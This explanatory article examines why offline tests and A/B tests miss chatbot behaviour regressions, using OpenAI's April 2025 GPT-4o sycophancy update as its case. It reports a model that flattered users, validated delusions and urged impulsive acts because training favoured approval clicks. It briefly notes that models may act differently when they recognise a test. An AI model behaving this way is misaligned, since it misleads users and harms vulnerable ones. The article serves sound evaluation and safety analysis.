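# Why offline evaluations and A/B tests can miss behavioural regressions in deployed chatbots

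## How a chatbot update is made, tested and released

A chatbot such as ChatGPT consists of a language model, which writes the replies, and the software around it. Chatbot companies replace the model from time to time, often without changing its name. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its model GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness.

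Before releasing an update to everyone, the company tests it with offline evaluations and A/B tests. In an offline evaluation, testers run the new version on a fixed or simulated set of prompts, without real users. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns real users to the new version or the old one and compares the two groups' average results. An update can do well on both tests and still treat people worse than the previous version did.

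### From base model to release candidate

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a faulty GPT-4o update, describes its process in some detail as of May 2025. Other developers may work differently.

The developer starts with a pre-trained base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. This model encodes a great deal of knowledge but has no settled way of treating a user. The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

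A reward signal is a score for some quality of a response. OpenAI's examples are whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written guidelines, and whether users like it. These qualities can conflict, so the model's behaviour depends heavily on how much weight each signal carries.

A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights of reward signals can change which reply gets the higher reward, even when the replies and their scores on each signal stay the same. Suppose that only two signals count, correctness *c* and user approval *u*, each between 0 and 1, and that the total reward is *R* = *w*·*c* + (1 − *w*)·*u*. A blunt, accurate reply scores *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.4. A flattering, less accurate reply scores *c* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.9. With *w* at 0.8, the blunt reply gets 0.80 and the flattering reply gets 0.66. With *w* at 0.6, the blunt reply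 gets 0.70 and the flattering reply gets 0.72. The order changes at *w* = 0.625.

An update rarely consists of one change. According to OpenAI, its teams often test many minor adjustments to the training process independently, then combine them into a single candidate. In the toy example, suppose two adjustments each lower *w* by 0.1 from its starting value of 0.8. Each looks harmless alone, since the blunt reply still wins by 0.75 to 0.69. Together they lower *w* to 0.6, and training then favours flattery. In its early assessment of the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that changes that had looked beneficial individually may together have tipped the model into sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or of their own interests.

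OpenAI evaluates the combined candidate before launch, but will detect a side effect of the merger only if one of the final checks measures it.

### What the checks measure

The table lists the checks OpenAI described in May 2025. The A/B test comes last, after the company has run its safety checks and believes the candidate is likely to be an improvement.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Can it block a release? |
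|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Scores, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for usefulness to users | Advisory |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly attempts at direct harm by a malicious user; also high-stakes questions, for instance about suicide or health | A verdict on whether the model meets the safety bar | Yes, though results on hallucination and deception mostly served to track progress |
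| Expert testing | Open-ended conversation between the candidate and experienced model designers | A judgement on whether the model feels helpful, respectful and true to the guidelines | Advisory |
| Small A/B test | Ordinary use by a small number of users | Average thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Advisory |

OpenAI adds checks on potentially frontier models for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also runs red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, on these models and on risky new product features. Before the GPT-4o failure, the strictest checks dealt with misuse and catastrophe, and nothing in the list treated a bad manner with ordinary users as an equally strong reason to stop a launch. OpenAI promised to change this after the failure.

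The way an offline evaluation is scored depends on what it tests. For a mathematics problem, a short program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Behaviour has no such answer key, so developers increasingly use a grader model, a language model that scores another model's responses against written criteria. OpenAI describes one such procedure on its alignment blog. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the company's behavioural guidelines, the conversation with the response under test, and a rubric that separates compliant from non-compliant responses. It returns a score from 1 to 7 with a rationale. OpenAI samples five scores for each response and uses the median to label it compliant or non-compliant.

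The median protects the result from a single erratic score. However, the conversion discards any drop in a response's score that does not cross the cut-off, so an update could make the chatbot's tone generally colder or sweeter without changing the final figure.

Expert testing, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", relies on people who know the intended behaviour well and can notice things that nobody wrote a test for. Their impressions are hard to weigh against favourable numbers. The A/B test is the only one of the four checks that draws on ordinary users, but it measures only what they click and how much they use the product.

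### What counts as a behavioural regression

A behavioural regression is a change for the worse in how a chatbot treats its users or does its work, judged against a stated standard or the previous version. Examples include flattery, false agreement, forgetfulness and odd verbal habits.

A behavioural regression is different from a loss of capability. If a new version can no longer solve an equation that the old one solved, a fixed set of equations will probably reveal the loss. But a new version might solve the equation when a user asks neutrally, yet endorse a wrong solution when the user confidently proposes one. It can still solve the equation, but no longer does so when that would mean contradicting the user. A test set that contains only the neutral question will miss this change. The distinction is sometimes unclear, since a chatbot that loses track of a long conversation may be unable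 to follow it or may merely fail to, but varying the circumstances while keeping the task the same usually helps to tell the two apart.

A behavioural regression is also different from a change that some users dislike. For example, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra describes a tendency towards detailed responses formatted with lists and tables, while its guide to GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, describes a model that is more concise and direct by default. Users who liked the tables have lost something, but that alone does not make the newer model worse. Other users will have wanted shorter answers. The change would be a regression if the shorter answers left out a warning that the user needed.

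One update can include both kinds of change. Tom's Guide reported that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed the model behind the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT, with the stated aim of making replies more concise and less excessively flattering. Whether more concise replies are better depends mostly on the reader, but less flattery is an improvement by a standard OpenAI had already written down, even if some users preferred the flattery.

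### The Model Spec as a standard

That standard is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) notes that Anthropic, a rival developer, uses a written "constitution" for a similar purpose. One reason for having such a document, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), is that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

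OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the Spec's rules differed in strength. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions, bound users and developers alike, while defaults applied until someone asked for something else. Truthfulness and objectivity were user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction could override. Tone and style were guideline-level defaults, which the model could adjust from hints in the conversation. Without being asked, an updated model could therefore match a user's chatty tone, but it could not bend the facts to suit them.

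OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents the new edition as a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and covers new and retired sections. In press coverage of the announcement, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is retiring most detailed style guidance and that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds OpenAI's reasoning that preferences vary with language, culture and person, and that the user's feedback and context are the evidence for them.

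The blogger thezvi disputes that the deleted material was only style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had cut back passages on kindness, loving humanity and being curious. The last two had been whole user-level sections. Thezvi regards these as commitments rather than style, but still concludes that the new Spec is close to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

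The new text keeps the standard on sycophancy. Newsroom America reports that the model should still approach questions objectively by default, and should not infer that a user wants a slanted answer from what it thinks the user would like to hear. The passages thezvi quotes from the new text support this. One criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Another gives the example of a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat and later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer sets out what supporters and critics think, rather than quietly taking the Democratic side.

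Testers now have fewer detailed rules on tone to cite when they think a new version has become cloying or cold but no less honest. That leaves them to compare it with the previous version and look at users' reactions, and the GPT-4o failure had already shown that users can react favourably even when behaviour gets worse.

Even where the Spec is explicit, a new version's failure to meet it does not prove a regression, since the old version may have fallen short by more. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to run up to three months ahead of its models and says openly that they do not yet fully reflect it. The Spec also changes. The October rewrite came only ten weeks after the previous edition, dated 18 August. OpenAI acknowledges that its models' compliance has risen over time in small part because it measured older models against newer policies. A fair comparison scores both versions against the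 same edition.

When training teaches a model something contrary to the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and resolves the conflict by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. There can be good reasons to amend a rule that turns out badly. But a developer that can amend its own standard can also change it so that a regression no longer counts as a violation, so it is worth comparing each update with the previous version even when a written standard exists.

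A standard also doesn't help a release process until someone builds a test from it. In April 2025, the Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's deployment process had no evaluation that tracked it.

### Five ways to miss a regression

A regression escapes most simply when the tests do not measure the behaviour that changed. Flattery, for example, does not lower a model's score on a set of coding problems, and adding more coding problems will not reveal it. Somebody has to think of the missing behaviour and write a test for it.

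Sometimes a test detects a regression but scores it as an improvement. If users give flattering replies a thumbs-up, a more sycophantic model gets a better score. A larger experiment then makes the problem worse because it increases statistical confidence in the wrong conclusion.

The effect may also be too small or too rare to show. A fault that appears in one conversation out of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing at all in a test set of 1,000 independent conversations, yet it would appear about a thousand times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily. More data does help with this problem, unlike when the effect has the wrong sign.

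The tested system may also differ from the deployed one. OpenAI says its Model Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory and custom instructions. A model that behaves well in a test with an empty memory may behave differently once it has months of stored facts about a user. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

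Finally, a company can release an update even after a test has detected a problem. Before the April 2025 release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well. More sensitive testing would not have settled this disagreement, because OpenAI still had to decide whether to give more weight to the experts' judgement or the A/B test results.

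## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began replacing the default version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company expected users to find the update fairly subtle, so it did not announce it beforehand and wrote release notes with little detail. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

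Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes someone who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports of more worrying replies. When one person claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

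OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the texts from before and after the change, which another user had extracted from the chatbot. OpenAI replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

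OpenAI confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and Willison later added a correction. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The system prompt had briefly looked like the whole explanation, particularly because an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, had written that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The new prompt was a stopgap while OpenAI withdrew the model itself.

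OpenAI began withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours to finish, because it wanted to keep the service stable. By late Tuesday all users were back on an older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. OpenAI published a short account of the failure that day and a much fuller one on Friday 2 May.

### OpenAI's explanation of the cause

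The short account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little thought about how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It adds that no single default personality can suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week, which is surely true but doesn't explain why the personality had suddenly got worse.

In its more specific account of 2 May, OpenAI said that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. The update also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The clicks probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

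Adding a signal can have this effect even if the old ones stay the same. In the earlier toy example, the blunt reply scored 0.80 and the flattering one 0.66. Suppose the developer now gives a share *v* of the total reward to a new signal based on clicks, on which the blunt reply scores 0.4 and the flattering reply 0.9, and leaves the remaining 1 − *v* to the old rewards. The flattering reply wins when 0.5*v* is greater than 0.14(1 − *v*), which happens when *v* exceeds about 0.22.

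OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and it remains the company's own finding. One could test it by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different ingredient each time, and seeing which versions became sycophantic, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not enabled independent verification.

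Outsiders cannot easily fill this gap. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. That month it also removed the developer version that tracked ChatGPT's current GPT-4o. The most recent snapshot still available dates from November 2024, five months before the failed update.

It is also unclear how new the use of clicks was. The first account says that OpenAI generally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, while the second describes it as an additional signal that came with this update. Willison and Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, both took the second account to mean that OpenAI had never used the clicks this way before. Perhaps the company had previously used them less directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that staff had given too much weight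 to exchanges users liked. If so, the size of the weight was as much a mistake as the choice of signal.

Nathan Lambert (2025) guesses at the mechanism in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A click rates a single response, while standard reward models learn from pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Lambert thinks this reward model was too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning always maximises the reward that is easiest to increase. "Always" is probably too strong, and OpenAI has published too little to confirm the rest, but his guess fits what the company has disclosed.

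### What the checks found

OpenAI's offline evaluations before the launch generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none tested for sycophancy. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

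OpenAI's accounts don't give separate results for the safety evaluations. The Times investigation reports that only the candidates that scored highest on intelligence and safety advanced to the A/B test, so the model presumably did well on the safety evaluations too.

The A/B test also went well, as the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI later concluded that the test had lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

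The remaining warning came from expert testers, who felt that something was slightly off. Some were concerned about a change in tone and style, but according to OpenAI, no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers" and launched the update, a decision it described a week later as the wrong call.

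### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries published their investigation in November 2025, after the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their report broadly agrees with OpenAI's account of the launch but adds several details that make the decision look worse.

Engineers had created many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to a handful, which they then A/B tested on users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had mentioned only "usage patterns" in its description of A/B tests. According to the Times report, the daily or weekly return rate was by April 2025 an important yardstick for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

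The company chose HH from several candidates. If flattery makes people more likely to approve of a chatbot and to return to it, then choosing between candidates by approval and return visits will tend to select a flattering one, even if nobody at the company wants that.

The report also gives more detail about the testers' warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it, though the two accounts could both be literally true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The discrepancy matters because it is more forgivable for managers to overrule a vague hunch than a specific complaint about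 something their own Model Spec forbids.

OpenAI restored an earlier version that it described as having "more balanced" behaviour. According to the Times, this version was a late-March update known internally as GG, and it was sycophantic too. Altman had more or less said so at the time, when he complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

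GG may well have been more balanced than HH and still too sycophantic. Using the previous version as the only standard can miss this. If GG had already become somewhat sycophantic, comparing HH with GG could show only the further increase, and returning to GG could undo only that increase.

OpenAI also had some warning of trouble before HH. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. The company's investigations team was then looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

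### The dispute over what went wrong

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI had not run the right tests and so did not know that its model was not following the company's goals. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that OpenAI should have a test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might plausibly violate. Sycophancy was an obvious candidate, since the Spec already discouraged it and other people had built tests for it.

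I think this is right as far as it goes, but it doesn't follow that a test would have prevented the launch.

Adler asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. Even a clearly bad score might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI did not then treat general behaviour as a reason to block a release. Mowshowitz points out that a new sycophancy test will not catch the next failure that nobody has thought to test for.

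Others blame the decision to launch. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Mowshowitz agrees, and argues that if testers sense something wrong, a company must at least find out why before it launches.

Lambert has more sympathy for the people who had to decide. He estimates that they had something like hundreds of signals, nearly all favourable. He also notes that models with slightly weird behaviour are common and that it can be very hard to say what is off about them. Whether it was reasonable to overrule the testers depends partly on how often they object to models that turn out to be fine. The rarer such false alarms are, the more weight their objection deserved, but neither OpenAI nor the Times gives a figure.

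Still, the evidence for this second view is fairly direct. OpenAI admits that it had a warning before the launch, weighed it against users' response and made the wrong decision. The lack of a test for the problem made that mistake easier, because the testers had no measurements to support their warning.

Lambert takes a more favourable view, that OpenAI made an error and quickly corrected it. He counts about three and a half days from start to finish and thinks the company handled the response very well. He rejects the suspicion, which he says is surprisingly common among respected people in AI, that OpenAI made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose and reversed course only because of the reaction. People who train model behaviour at AI companies had told him that they were not thinking about user retention at all.

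The later Times reporting complicates this defence but does not refute it. The product team was certainly paying attention to retention, but the people who trained HH may not have been the people who chose it. The Times reporting does not show that anyone intended to produce flattery.

The bigger problem for the favourable view of the rollback is that it did not end GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew HH, the April update, within days because its flattery was blatant enough for users to mock. GG, the version it had replaced, was apparently milder, and it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o with a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

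### Effects on users

There is good evidence of what the model did during those few days, because users published its replies and OpenAI confirmed the general pattern. There is much less evidence of how this affected people. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said he began receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email as usual, but he called this purely anecdotal.

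Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not attribute the cases to HH, and the cases alone cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It analysed conversations from after the release of GPT-5, so the figures do not show whether the April update made matters worse.

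Emotional reliance on ChatGPT had already been growing before the April 2025 update. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between December 2022 and November 2025. They tracked how often people posted about various topics and tested whether the trends changed around twelve major model releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise more steeply when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, eleven months before the update. Their monitoring method, applied to the same posts, would have detected the increase by October 2024.

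Dai and colleagues do not claim to have formally shown that GPT-4o caused the rise. OpenAI released other features around the same time, and people who post on Reddit are not typical of ChatGPT's users. Their method also allowed for changes only at the release dates, so a change attributed to GPT-4o could have begun somewhat earlier or later. Even so, the timing makes it unlikely that HH started the trend, though it may have made some cases worse.

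The lawsuits against OpenAI make much stronger, unproven claims. In the best-known case, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before OpenAI released HH.

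Many of the other suits also concern more than the April update. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding. This litigation centres on the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to get ahead of Google. Florida sued the company on 1 June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated complaints on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A ruling on the 2024 launch could establish whether OpenAI tested the original GPT-4o adequately, but it would not by itself show what harm HH did during its few days in use.

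## What fixed test sets leave out, and how behavioural tests fill the gaps

OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy when it launched the April 2025 update. Adding one was the obvious fix, but even a test of the right behaviour can miss a regression if its conversations are too short for the fault to appear or its grader rewards the fault. And if the test does detect a loss in one area, gains elsewhere can hide it in the final average.

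### Missing and worn-out prompts

Prompts that bring out sycophancy are hard to write. A test set of business plans and amateur poems would have measured the April update's flattery, but not its tendency to validate users' doubts and fuel their anger.

Test prompts also stop being useful as models improve. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes a standard set of requests for forbidden content that recent models handle almost perfectly. OpenAI said the set was no longer useful for detecting incremental changes and that it would soon stop publishing the results. A new version could get noticeably worse at refusing harder requests and still score close to 100%, because the set contains hardly any of them.

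In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica compares this work to whack-a-mole. Whenever developers add a new kind of feedback to training, they may have to search the model's whole behaviour for new faults. Jessica doubts that the search can be complete, because the standards may keep shifting as people use chatbots in new ways. That is probably right, but old tests are still useful. For example, a sycophancy test that OpenAI wrote because of one bad update can catch the same fault in later updates.

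Models may also act differently when they recognise a prompt as part of a test.

### Conversations that end too early

In many tests, the model writes one reply to one message. Suppose a chatbot always answers correctly at first, but has a 10% chance of abandoning its answer each time the user objects. A single-turn test would miss this. After ten objections, the chance that the chatbot has abandoned its answer at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

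A developer can test longer conversations by fixing the earlier messages on both sides and having the new model write only the next reply. This is closer to real use, but another model wrote the earlier replies. If the new model would have flattered the user from the beginning, the test misses most of that flattery because the earlier replies have already set a more sober tone. Conversely, a transcript full of flattery can lead a model that wouldn't otherwise flatter the user to continue in the same way.

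Some evidence suggests that longer conversations are harder for models. In *New benchmark shows top LLMs struggle in real mental health care*, RicardoRei describes MindEval, a benchmark he helped build at Sword Health. It simulates therapy sessions and scores each conversation as a whole. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, averaged below 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and they did worse over 40 turns than over 20. A test set that stops after a turn or two cannot reveal faults that grow with the length of a conversation. These results don't show that every fault does, and therapy is an unusually demanding use.

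### Graders that share the fault

A grader model can have the same weakness as the model it scores. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic paper that found sycophancy to be a general behaviour of AI assistants and attributed it partly to human judgements that favour sycophantic replies. A grader that has learned from similar judgements may give flattering replies high marks for helpfulness, so scores could rise as a chatbot becomes more sycophantic.

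Written criteria, such as an instruction to penalise praise that the user's work doesn't justify, reduce this risk. They don't remove it, because the grader still has to decide which praise is justified.

A grader may also favour models from its own maker. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge replies from 15 models made by four companies, including OpenAI, and they acknowledge this possible bias. When they repeated the judging with o3, an older OpenAI model, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one judge, but this is much weaker evidence against a bias towards OpenAI, since OpenAI made both judges.

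Using graders from several companies is a better check. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) does this for replies about mental health. *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation of the Adolescent Mental Health AI* (2026) combines three grader models and compares their scores with human labels. Agreement among graders is not enough by itself, because three models can all miss the same problem.

Human labels are not a perfect standard either. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a grader with web access to find factual errors, and the grader agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. When OpenAI looked through the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the reviewers did. This is a reasonable defence of the grader for factual claims, which someone can look up, but it would be harder to make for tone, where there may be no fact that settles whether the grader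 or the person is right.

Some grading errors do little harm in a comparison. If a grader is equally harsh on the old and new versions, the difference between their scores may still be about right. The comparison becomes less reliable when the update changes something the grader misjudges.

Reply length is a common source of distortion in test scores. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, scores replies against criteria written by physicians, and a longer reply has more chances to meet them. OpenAI estimated this effect by running several models at different levels of verbosity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), it now deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. Without this adjustment, an update that merely made replies 1,000 characters longer might gain about six points.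 Some of that gain could be deserved, since longer replies sometimes contain more useful information, but the raw score doesn't distinguish useful additions from padding.

The length adjustment can also change how large an improvement looks. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0 on HealthBench after adjustment, against 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, a gain of 3.6 points. The unadjusted scores were 52.1 and 50.9, a gain of only 1.2. So two-thirds of the reported gain comes from how OpenAI chose to adjust for length, which favoured the newer model because its replies averaged 1,514 characters instead of 1,922.

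### What an average hides

Suppose a test set has ten equally weighted categories, one of which measures sycophancy. If an update lowers the sycophancy score from 90 to 70 and raises each of the other nine scores by 2.5 points, the average goes up by a quarter of a point. Anyone who looks only at the average will think the update was a slight improvement.

Real results are often mixed. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations drawn from ChatGPT, GPT-5's fast model handled requests about crime better than GPT-4o did, but it did worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. Both declines were statistically significant. OpenAI's researchers read the replies about sexual exploitation and judged the violations to be of low severity. They could single out those replies only because OpenAI had kept the categories separate.

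An average is even less informative when the important cases are rare in the set. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. Of these, 26.8% concerned postpartum depression, 4.5% suicidal crisis, 1.5% eating disorders and 0.9% (about three conversations) psychosis. If each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations counts equally, a new version of a chatbot could go from perfect replies to worthless ones in all three psychosis conversations, and its average would fall by 0.06 points out of 100.

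In the models the study tested, mental health scores ranged from 3.4 points below the overall score to 4.7 points above it. The overall score was therefore a poor guide to how a given model would do on mental health, although it didn't consistently overstate performance. Reporting each category separately is an easy improvement, but three conversations are far too few for a reliable score on psychosis, so evaluators also need to write more.

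### How much of a difference is chance

Even a good test set is only a sample of what people might write. If the old version passes 80% of 500 independent items and the new version passes 77% of another 500, the difference could be due to chance, so the new version isn't necessarily worse.

The standard error of the difference is about √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, either way, so the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 2. If the new version really is 3 points worse, a test of this size will produce a statistically significant result only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take roughly 2,900 items for each version.

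A cheaper solution is to run both versions on the same items. Some items are easy for any model and others are hard for any model, and neither kind shows much about which version is better. A paired comparison removes this shared variation and looks only at the items on which the versions differ. For example:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old version passes** | 375 | 25 |
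| **Old version fails** | 10 | 90 |

The old version still passes 400 items and the new one 385, so the fall is still 3 points. The new version fails 25 items that the old one passed, and passes 10 that the old one failed. The standard error of a paired difference is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*, where *b* is the number of items only the old version passed, *c* the number only the new version passed and *n* the total number of items. Here it is about 1.2 points, so the 95% interval now runs from a fall of 5.3 points to a fall of 0.7, which excludes zero.

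Pairing helps less when the two versions disagree more often. If the new version had lost 65 items and gained 50, the net fall would be the same, but the interval would be plus or minus 4.2 points, hardly narrower than before. A model's replies also vary between runs, so an item can switch from pass to fail by chance. Testers can reduce this variation by sampling several replies to each item and averaging their scores.

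These calculations assume that the items are independent. Developers often produce a large set by rewording a small number of prompts, which makes the set less informative than its size suggests. If a tester writes ten versions of each of 50 prompts, and a model always does equally well on all ten versions of a prompt, the 500 items are only as informative as 50. In an unpaired comparison, the interval then widens from 5 points to about 16.

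OpenAI reported that GPT-5's fast model scored lower than GPT-4o on three further categories of forbidden content, and attributed these declines to "natural noise" because they were not statistically significant. They may well have been noise, but a non-significant result shows only that the test couldn't distinguish the change from chance, and a small test can reliably detect only large changes. A confidence interval would be more useful than a significance result because it would show how large a decline is still consistent with the data.

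A developer can also make the opposite mistake. Checking 20 independent categories at the usual 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing has changed. In either case, it is sensible to repeat the test on new items when a result looks suspicious.

### Testing whether the answer follows the user

The basic sycophancy test keeps the question the same and changes what the user appears to believe. In 2022, Anthropic built evaluations that gave a model a short biography of a user with particular views, then asked it to choose between two answers to a question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. Choosing the answer such a user would favour counted as agreeing with the user.

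A test for sycophancy should measure how much the model's answers change with the user's opinion, not just how often the model agrees, because the user may be right. Let *a* be the chance that the model chooses answer A when the user favours A, and *b* the chance that it chooses A when the user favours B. The effect of the user's opinion is *a* − *b*. If the model chooses A 90% of the time whichever answer the user favours, the effect is zero, even though the model agrees with nearly everyone who favours A. If it chooses A 90% of the time when the user favours A and 30% of the time when the user favours B, the effect is 0.6.

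This design works well for questions with a correct answer, such as the earlier example of a user who confidently proposes a wrong solution to an equation. It also works for questions without one, because the tester only needs to check whether the model is consistent.

The wording of a test affects its results, though. Anthropic's test of political questions started the model's answer with "I believe the better option is", which pushed it to pick a side. A chatbot in normal use might decline to choose, and the tester then has to decide whether that counts as a pass. A model may also defer to the user's view when it is presented one way but not another. The view can appear in a biography, as a tentative guess or as a firm assertion, or it can be implied, as when someone shares a poem and says they wrote it.

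For this reason, a good score on one version of the test would not have shown whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed" after the rollback, as Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in May 2025. Answering him would take several versions, with the user's opinion stated at different strengths and on different subjects. The tests should also detect overcorrection. A chatbot that contradicts every user would do very well on a test that only penalises agreement, but its *a* − *b* would be negative, and it would be no more honest than one that flatters everyone.

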